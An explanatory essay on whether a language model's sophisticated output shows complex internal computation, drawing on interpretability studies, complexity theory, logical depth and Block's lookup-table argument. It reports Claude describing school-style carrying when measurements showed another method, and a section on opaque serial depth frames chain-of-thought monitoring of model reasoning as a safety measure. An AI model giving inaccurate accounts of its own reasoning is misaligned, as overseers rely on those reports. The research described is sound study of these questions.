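# Whether the complexity of a model's output reveals complexity of its internal computation

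## The inference, and how a language model produces an output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its users see only text, and when an answer would have taken a person several steps of thought, they commonly infer that the model went through something comparable. They are inferring the complexity of the computation from the sophistication of the output. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this inference is sound, and researchers have begun to check it by measuring what happens inside models as they answer.

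Much of that checking uses very short prompts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic mainly in Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their running example is the prompt "226 - 68 =", which the model completes with 158. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

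Both answers are correct, but neither shows how the model produced it. A person with pencil and paper would reach 158 by borrowing, taking 8 from 16 and then 6 from 11. But Llama3-8B handles each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and only about half a million subtractions in that range have a non-negative result, so a network of that size could conceivably store a table of the answers. A person would reach Austin by first identifying the state as Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues raise the possibility that the model had memorized the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. The model could also have used a cruder method, producing "Austin" because it is a likely word in any text that mentions both a capital and a Texan city.

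### The premises

Spelled out, the inference from a sophisticated answer needs three premises.

1. The output is sophisticated.
2. Only a complex process produces outputs like it.
3. That process ran inside the model when it answered, and not earlier, in the authors of its training text or in training.

The conclusion is that the model's computation was complex.

People seldom dispute that the output is sophisticated, but the claim depends on how sophistication is measured. The output "158" is only three characters long, and it seems sophisticated because of the work a person would do to produce it.

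The other two premises are easy to run together, and an old case helps to separate them. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums. When someone asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators put blinkers on him, sent the crowd away and swapped the questioner, and they found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was picking up small, unintended cues. A multiplication did take place, then, and a complex enough process lay behind the fourteen taps, but the multiplication happened in the questioner's head. (Reading a human face is not a trivial feat either. It is just not arithmetic.)

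The hard work behind a language model's output may have been done earlier, either by the people who wrote its training text or during training. A proof may have taken a mathematician months, but a model that has stored it only needs to reproduce it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training works. Developers start with random parameters (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network) and have the model predict the next word trillions of times, while a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each attempt. A search on that scale can produce a rule that takes little computation to apply.

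People also infer a simple computation from a plain or wrong output. A reader might suppose that little went into the one-word answer "Austin." More often, critics see a model fail a child's puzzle and conclude that all its processing is shallow. This inference assumes that a complex process would have produced a better output.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise an inference closely related to the one from complex output to complex computation. They call it the "Performance–Existence Fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. They point out that children give irrelevant answers and burst into tears on the orders of an imaginary friend, yet nobody doubts that children have rich inner lives. Their point about minds also applies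 to computation, but they overstate it. If a model solves a problem and then fails at every rewording of it, the failures are surely some evidence about how it solved the original. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) more cautiously treat performance as "at best defeasible evidence" of underlying competence. A model may succeed by relying on a superficial regularity in the test, or fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity in question.

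### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B splits the prompt "226 - 68 =" into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer, 158, is also a single token. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and assigns the highest to 158.

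Each token enters the network as a vector, which in Llama3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. The vector then goes through a stack of 32 layers, each of which has two parts.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted combination of information from that token and the ones before it, giving more relevant tokens larger weights. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector at "it" take in information from "class". Several attention heads run in parallel in every layer, and each can track a different kind of relation. In the subtraction, the vector at the equals sign starts with no information about 226 or 68. The model makes its prediction from this last position, so attention has to bring that information there.

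The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in Llama3-8B. A neuron responds more or less strongly to the incoming vector, and the strength of its response is a number, a. It then contributes a vector v, fixed in training, multiplied by a. Nikankin and colleagues write the output of the whole MLP as the sum of these contributions:

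a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A neuron whose vector favours the token 158 therefore pushes the prediction towards 158 whenever it responds, and a stronger response pushes harder.

Attention and the MLP each add their result to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a vector x leaves attention as x + attention(x), and the MLP then adds its own result. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added, so researchers can examine what each component contributed. A final matrix turns the total at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities.

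The network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, including the neurons' responses and the vectors in the residual stream. They change with the prompt, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A forward pass is one complete run from tokens to probabilities. To write a longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the input and runs again.

Both prompts call for an immediate answer. The model writes nothing before answering, so if Texas plays any part in getting from Dallas to Austin, it must do so in the activations of a single forward pass. A user could instead ask for the reasoning first. The model might then write that Dallas is in Texas before naming the capital, and those words would be part of the input to every later pass. Such text, called a chain of thought, can carry an intermediate result into later passes. But it is also output, so the same question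 arises about what computation produced each of its tokens. Asking the model how it reached an answer does not help much either. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a plain-language account of the research by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but the researchers' measurements pointed to a different method.

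A standard transformer runs each of its layers once for every token, whether the token is easy or hard to predict. Some models add an "early exit" that lets an easy token skip the remaining layers. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but the amount doesn't depend on the text's difficulty. So when Llama3-8B continues "To be or not to" with "be", it uses the same 32 layers as when it produces 158.

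"Complex" therefore has to refer to how the computation is organised, such as whether one intermediate result feeds into the next or whether the same procedure would work for other inputs, rather than to the number of calculations. Anthropic speaks of billions of computations for every word a model writes. If that were enough for complexity, even the simplest output would come from complex computation, and the sophistication of the output would be irrelevant to the inference. Organisation is difficult to measure, but a network can be active throughout while little of that activity affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers, some 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to solve arithmetic problems correctly.

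### Judging by behaviour and judging by the inside

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the best-known case for crediting a model with intelligence because of its performance, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski, who criticises their method, describes how they borrowed tests from psychology and asked for combinations of fields that the training text was unlikely to contain, so that a memorised answer could not explain a success. They wrote that one conversation about mathematics "reflects profound understanding of the undergraduate-level mathematical concepts discussed", despite a slip in one expression. But the novelty of a question doesn't show that the model worked out the answer. The model cannot have looked it up, but it may have used rules of thumb that happen to cover new cases as well as old ones.

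Cappelen and Dever rely on behaviour in another way. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and deny that analysing a model's internal workings can reveal mental states at all. But their conclusion is about minds, and it doesn't settle whether the computation that produced "Paris" was long.

Others see pattern matching in the same performance. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that "similar outputs can arise from fundamentally different underlying processes." Their main illustration compares how people and language models judge whether news sources are reliable. The final verdicts often agreed, but the criteria differed, and where evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident classifications. This is a good reason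 not to infer a human-like process from a human-like verdict. It is a much weaker reason for the essay's further claim that what models do is "statistical approximation", because the output no more establishes a crude process than a sophisticated one.

Sceptics often fill that gap with a description of the machine. Cappelen and Dever quote the writer Cal Newport, who attributed ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", and they object that a true description of a thing does not show that the thing is *just* that. A hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but it is also money. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this habit "Justaism" and object that people who argue this way do not specify which critical capacity the models are supposed to lack. Millière and Buckner say the mistake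 is to confuse the objective that shaped a system, predicting the next token, with a full description of what the system does. A model does perform the multiplications Newport describes, but it performs them whether it is producing a comma or a proof, so they do not distinguish the two cases.

Grzankowski is among those who want to examine a model's internal processes, because "how processes are carried out matters" for intelligence and understanding. He explains why behaviour seems to suffice in other cases. When a child passes a psychological test, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, observers already know that the brain resembles a human one in its workings and evolutionary history, and this knowledge supports the inference from behaviour to process. They have no such knowledge about a language model, and its output may instead reflect its training on a large part of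 the internet, an explanation that hardly arises for a crow.

Researchers disagree about how much behavioural evidence can still show. The 2025 paper *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* takes the strictest position, denying that benchmark scores can ever "pile up high enough to graduate to a causal claim". That seems right for scores alone. But the people who exposed the horse Clever Hans did so without looking inside him. They changed one condition at a time and watched what happened to his answers, which is a causal experiment, as Grzankowski concedes. Millière and Buckner therefore want both controlled tests on new material and interventions on the model's internals.

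Controlled tests can't always identify how a model computes its answer, as "226 - 68 =" shows. Suppose a model gave the right answer to every one of those half a million subtractions. That would rule out a table with gaps and any rule of thumb with exceptions in that range. It would not distinguish a complete table from a procedure for borrowing, because both give the same output for every input in that range. Only inspecting the model's internals could do that, and inspection is limited too. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic says the work takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of some tens of words. Nobody has inspected the computation behind most of what language models write, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes explainable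 AI as still far from its goal of accounting for everything these models do.

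## What counts as a complex output and as a complex computation

The complexity of an output can be measured by its length, the length of its shortest description, or the effort a person would need to produce it, and these measures often give different results. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints "158" answers the prompt "226 - 68 =" correctly and is shorter than any program that subtracts, but a person would have to work the answer out. The complexity of a computation can also be measured in several ways, so anyone who infers a complex computation from a complex output has to choose a measure for each.

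### Measures of an output

Length is a crude measure of an output's complexity. A model stuck in a loop can print the same sentence for pages. The correct answer to "Is this 400-digit number prime?" is one word, though working it out takes a lot of arithmetic.

Description length is more informative. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly doesn't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

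But a string can look like coin flips and still have a short description. The digits of pi show no obvious pattern, and an ordinary file compressor finds no repetition in them, yet a few lines of code can print any number of them. Rule 30, a cellular automaton that Stephen Wolfram studied in the early 1980s, is even simpler. It consists of a row of black and white cells that all update together according to a fixed rule. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Eight bits are enough to state the rule, one for each possible pattern of three cells. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues so irregularly that Wolfram's software Mathematica used it as a source of random numbers.

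A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, so a gigabyte of output may have a description of a few thousand bits, consisting of the seed and the program. Cryptographers design these generators so that no feasible test can tell the output from coin flips, although nobody has proved that any generator achieves this. If one does, someone who sees only its output has no practical way to tell that a short description exists. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, for every string, and compressing a string gives only an upper limit on it.

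Description length is also highest for sequences of coin flips, which nobody would call sophisticated. In everyday use, "complex" usually means difficult for a person, and that depends on what people happen to be good at. In Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, the Harvard researcher Eran Malach points out that people add two 20-digit numbers step by step instead of writing down the answer at once. A computer chip needs only a handful of instructions for the same sum. People recognise a friend's face without noticeable effort, but computer scientists took decades to get machines to do it well.

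None of these measures suits a single short answer. The description length of "158" is tiny however the model arrived at it. The measures are more useful for a mapping from questions to answers, because a program for the mapping needs either a rule or a large table. This is why the strongest results linking outputs to computation concern correct answers to every question of a given kind rather than a single answer.

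### Measures of a computation

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a light switch as a simple example of a state that changes step by step. Suppose the light is off at first and eight people walk past, each either flipping the switch or leaving it alone. There are several ways to work out whether the light is on at the end.

| Method | Operations | Longest chain of dependent operations | Storage |
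|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the switch from person to person | 7 | 7 | 1 bit, the current state |
| Combine people in pairs, then pairs of pairs | 7 | 3 | up to 4 partial results |
| Find the answer in a table of all cases | 8 choices between branches | 8 | 256 stored answers |

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. The first two methods use the same number of operations, but pairing cuts the serial depth from 7 to 3 because the four pairs can be computed at the same time. With a thousand people, the serial depth is 999 for following the switch and 10 for pairing, and the table would have to hold more than 10³⁰¹ answers.

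A mechanism also has a description length. The instruction for following the switch takes one sentence, however many people walk past. A table written out in full doubles in size with each extra person. (This table happens to follow from the instruction, so it has a short description after all. Most tables of the same size have none.)

A language model performs about the same number of operations for every token, so counting them doesn't distinguish complex computations from simple ones. Serial depth is closer to what people mean when they say an answer took several steps of thought, because each step builds on an earlier result. Theorists have also proved more about serial depth than about the other measures.

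### Logical depth

In 1988 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of how much computation it takes to produce an output. The logical depth of a string is roughly the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs that are nearly as short as the shortest one. Without the restriction on length, every string would be shallow, because a program can contain the whole string and print it.

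A deep string has a short description, but computing the string from that description takes many steps. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program more or less just prints a stored copy of them.

It is hard to prove that a particular string is deep, because knowing a long computation that produces it is only weak evidence that no short one exists. The obvious way to find the thousandth cell in the middle column of Rule 30 is to work out all the rows above it, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether it can be done with much less work. Simon Plouffe found a shortcut for pi in 1995, a formula that gives the base-16 digit at a chosen position without computing the digits before it.

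Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets over a century. It holds no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. He suggested that the value of a message lies in the work its sender has plausibly done and its receiver no longer has to do.

A text with high logical depth in Bennett's sense, such as a memorised proof, is good evidence that a long computation took place at some point in its history. But someone who owns an ephemeris (a table of astronomical positions) can copy it in a time proportional to its length, and the copy is exactly as deep as the original. Bennett also proved a slow growth law, which says that a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow material into something deep. So if a language model prints a deep text after little computation, the depth was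 almost certainly already in the prompt or the parameters. Logical depth can therefore support the premise that only a complex process produces such outputs, but not the further premise that the process ran while the model was answering.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind apply serial depth to language models. They formally define how long a chain of operations a model can carry out without writing anything down. Their interest is in safety. If hard tasks need long chains of reasoning, and a model can only carry these out by writing a chain of thought, then people can monitor its reasoning by reading what it writes.

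Counting layers would be the simplest approach, but it is unclear what should count as one layer. They borrow the idea of a circuit from complexity theory instead. A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fixed function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth of a neural network is then

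Depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f and has a size polynomial in S,

where f is the function that the network computes from input to output and S is its number of parameters.

Opaque serial depth is depth measured only over the stretches of computation between points that the user marks as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning may perform a very long chain of operations overall, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass.

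The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), which gives a depth of 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the ReLU (1), which gives 4.
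- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in the same way (2), which gives 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but no chain of them is longer than 9. The gap grows quickly with width. If each hidden layer had 4,096 neurons, the network would perform about 34 million operations, but its depth would be only 29, because adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds.

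Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same procedure to Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, at the maximum text length each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers use attention over only 512 tokens and contribute 169 each to the total. The other four use attention over the whole text and contribute 181 each at the full length of 32,768 tokens. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and the last vector into scores at the end adds the remaining 48. Doubling the text length adds only 8 to the total, two for each of the four layers that attend to the whole text. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

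These figures are upper bounds on what a forward pass could do, not measurements of what any pass does. The calculation uses only the model's architecture and the prompt's length, so a Gemma 3 1B with random parameters, which would output gibberish, has the same bound of 4,490 as the trained model. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the available depth models use in practice.

The bounds are also loose because finding the shallowest possible circuit, which the definition requires, is generally intractable. The calculation instead counts the longest path through the network's own diagram, so writing the same network differently changes the count. The automated calculator that the team released gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, about 28% above the figure they derived by hand. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* allows more powerful gates, and its rule of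 thumb for standard transformers gives about 2,000 for the same model. The absolute numbers therefore mean little outside a single convention, though comparisons within one can still be useful. Under its own convention, Redwood Research finds that no open-source model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and reports that the depth of open models has not grown much in recent years. The depths of closed models are unknown.

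Without the limit on circuit size, the definition would fail. Any function of n input bits has a circuit of depth about n if the circuit may contain a table of the right output for every input, but the number of gates is then exponential in n. With Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a table of all five-token prompts would need more than 10²⁷ entries. If such tables counted, a network that worked through a very long chain of steps could get a low depth merely because its answers could in principle be stored, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject as unreasonable. "Polynomial in S" limits how circuit size grows across a family of networks but sets no definite ceiling for any one of them, so Redwood Research uses a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates.

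Even with the limit, formal depth is a property of the function, however the network computes it. A wasteful network and an efficient one compute the same function if they always give the same outputs, so they have the same formal depth. The definition measures the least serial work that any circuit of reasonable size needs to produce those outputs. If someone could prove that this minimum is high for some task, correct outputs would require a deep computation.

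### Answers that require depth

Such results exist, subject to some conditions, and the standard example is composing permutations. Five numbered boxes each hold the ball with the same number. If we swap the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, ball 5 ends up in box 3. Working this out is easy for three swaps, and the question is how the difficulty changes as the list of swaps gets longer.

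Only the number of swaps grows, so the task stays simple by most measures. The answer is one digit, and the rule takes a sentence. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out that five objects have only 120 arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one. Merrill and colleagues show that less artificial tasks also contain the problem. It is part of following a chess game when each move is written only as a starting square and a target square, and they show that programs that reassign variables and stories about people trading coins can encode it too.

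The swaps don't have to be followed one at a time, because two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which can be worked out without knowing where the balls are. A thousand swaps therefore reduce to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds to one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved more generally that a transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states over T steps using a depth proportional to the logarithm of T. The paper calls such solutions shortcuts. They save only on depth and are correct for every input of the given length, whereas "shortcut" often refers to a trick that works only on familiar inputs.

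Some systems need even less. The light switch ends up on if the number of flips is odd, so a single layer can handle any number of people: attention adds up all the flips at once, and the MLP converts the total into odd or even. Liu and colleagues show that a depth independent of T is enough for every system that decomposes into counters and memory cells. With five boxes this fails. The order of the swaps matters, and no decomposition of that sort gets rid of the dependence. (The algebraic term is that the permutations of five objects form a non-solvable group. Those of four objects are still solvable.)

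Whether a cleverer construction could solve the five-box problem at constant depth is a question about complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and a gate may check whether at least k of its inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could compose these permutations, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

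Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering immediately, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They attribute this limit to each layer processing all tokens in parallel, the design that made transformers practical to train. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed depth can track five boxes correctly through lists of swaps of every length. Any machine of reasonable size that does so must use a depth that grows with the list, so here the output does entail something about the computation.

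Correct answers require only modest depth, though, because pairing solves the problem in logarithmic depth. The required depth is therefore at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of swaps. For a thousand swaps, pairing takes ten rounds of a small fixed operation. Other tasks probably require more depth. For instance, theorists expect that logarithmic depth is not enough to solve systems of linear equations.

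### The conditions on the bound

The lower bound depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time has even been proved to lie outside TC⁰. Similar limits on other tasks also depend on unproved conjectures. For example, deciding whether two points in a network are connected also seems to need a growing depth, but the bounds described in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) rest on a different conjecture, about how many rounds of communication parallel machines need for the task.

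As with opaque serial depth, the network's size matters, because the theorem covers only transformers whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant-depth network could memorise the answer to every list of a given length, but only if it were exceptionally wide. The theorem also requires that the precision of the numbers inside the network grow at most logarithmically with the length of the text, a looser limit than the fixed 16 or 32 bits of real models.

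The bound also applies only if the model answers at once. If a transformer can instead write out intermediate steps in proportion to the list's length, it can in principle record the arrangement after every swap and get the right answer at any length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a chain of thought that grows only logarithmically is not enough, because it leaves the model within TC⁰. Models that can write out steps can still fail. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), three of ten models solved all five documents describing 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. The bound also doesn't apply to designs that repeat a block of layers as often as needed, such as the one in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025).

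The condition that matters most for reading a model's output is that the answers must be correct at every length, without limit. In their 2025 paper Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how far a fixed depth can go. They describe transformers that handle any problem of this type, for inputs of up to n tokens, with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With one token per swap, 32 layers, the number in Llama3-8B, are enough for every list of up to 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for every list of up to 262,144. This doesn't mean that Llama3-8B can do it. The proof concerns a slightly idealised transformer with suitable parameters, and training may never find them.

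In this case, training did find solutions with similar proportions. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a close relative of the five-box problem, and recorded the furthest position in the sequence at which each still reached 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that distance required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Width helped much less. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, doubling the width increased the distance by only about seven tokens. The fits use a handful of model sizes and the best training run for each, but they suggest that depth limits real networks roughly as the theory predicts.

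The bound therefore never applies to a finite set of correct answers. By the formula, a transformer with 85 layers could answer correctly for every possible list of up to a million swaps and still fail on longer lists, so its depth need not grow. Real tests cover only a small sample of the possible lists. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shallow transformers learned to track 19 systems, including the permutations of five objects, with over 99% accuracy on new sequences of 100 steps. They were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they had not just memorised the answers. But accuracy dropped when the team took networks trained on the light-switch problem and tested them on longer sequences, or on sequences with unusually many or few flips. The networks had probably learned to count the flips but not what to do with totals that were rare in training.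 A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every step, stayed at 100%.

Little in complexity theory applies to tests of this kind, which provide nearly all the evidence about language models. As Daniel Hsu of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine, "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine." Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem that theorists conjecture lies outside TC⁰, then testing it on harder instances than it has seen. They argue that perfect generalisation would hint that the problem has a shallow solution and that the conjecture is wrong.

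## Stored answers, from lookup tables to memorised text

A lookup table, which pairs each question with a stored answer, can produce any finite set of correct answers. A system that answers this way computes very little, however sophisticated its answers are. Philosophers have used the example of a table large enough for a whole conversation to argue that we can't tell from behaviour what kind of process produced it. Language models are much too small to hold that table, but they do store a good deal of text, and researchers have several ways of checking whether an answer comes from it.

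### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a judge exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. As Shieber recounts in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that someone could in principle build a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli", and that it would pass without doing anything people ordinarily call thinking.

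Ned Block developed this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

1. English has finitely many words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large enough team could in principle list them all.
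3. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge's next remark it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
4. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent.

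Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produced it, and being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block imagines the programmers giving the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, and he says the resulting machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers have since named the machine Blockhead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present it as a knockdown objection to Turing's test. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

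That dispute matters less if the question is whether a complex output requires a complex computation. The description of Blockhead specifies its computation, so we can judge that computation without relying on intuitions about intelligence. The conversations are arranged as a tree, and for each remark the machine follows one branch and types the reply stored there. Its description length is enormous because a full description includes every entry, but the machine uses hardly any of those entries to produce a given reply.

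### Replies to the argument

One objection is that no such machine could exist, because the table would be too large. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all 100-token prompts would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities each. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

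He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that the machine could be smaller if the test used Basic English, which has 850 words, or if the machine aimed to do only as well as a real person, who would get bored and stop paying attention. He admits that these changes only delay the combinatorial explosion.

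A machine that is only logically possible can still refute a definition. But someone who infers a complex computation from a language model's reply is making a claim about an actual machine, and can fairly disregard machines that could never exist. The objection that Blockhead is physically impossible therefore fails against Block's own conclusion, but it works against using Blockhead directly to explain what language models do.

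Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled the table. Block agrees about his own machine, since if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability. But he denies that every designed machine only reproduces its designers' intelligence, since a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own. He also notes that Blockhead would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would still be too elementary.

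The same distinction applies to language models. When a model reproduces an answer from its training text, the answer reflects the author's work, but knowing how the model got its parameters doesn't tell us how much it computes when it uses them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition Block was attacking, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block responded that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns internal processing. Shieber points out that the storage grows exponentially in Block's machine, rather than the search, and that banning exponential storage in effect bans memorising the conversations. He then argues that behaviour can show whether a system meets this condition.

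Suppose a judge picks 1,000 conversations at random from all those possible, and the system replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all conversations, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10²⁷. To handle half of them from memory, the system would need storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber takes 10¹²⁰ bits as an upper limit on what the universe can store and generously raises it to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations of 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. In the longer *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he says that this only defeats Block's objection and does not prove that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

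The argument depends on drawing conversations at random from everything that could be said. But people ask language models for the same recipes, explanations and programs over and over, so a modest store of answers could cover many of the prompts a model receives. A model could therefore have a high success rate on popular questions while relying heavily on recall.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that, mathematically, a lookup table exists that would pass any conversational test of limited length. An argument about whether computers could pass such a test therefore has to consider resources, such as how fast the program grows as the conversation gets longer. A system of realistic size has to produce the table's entries from something far shorter than the table itself.

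But compression doesn't require much computation. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, as a program of some two hundred lines that looks for keywords in a fixed order of priority. To "My father is afraid of everybody" it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?", because "father" ranks above "everybody". ELIZA can reply to any remark without storing a table of remarks. Weizenbaum's secretary even asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Limits on size rule out the complete table but not short programs, even very crude ones.

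### When a table would fit

For narrower tasks, the table may be small enough to fit in a model, depending on how much the model can store. John Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training hundreds of transformers, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on random strings. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the team added more strings, the amount each model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

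At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This extrapolates beyond the sizes tested, but other work supports it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a study in which the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size.

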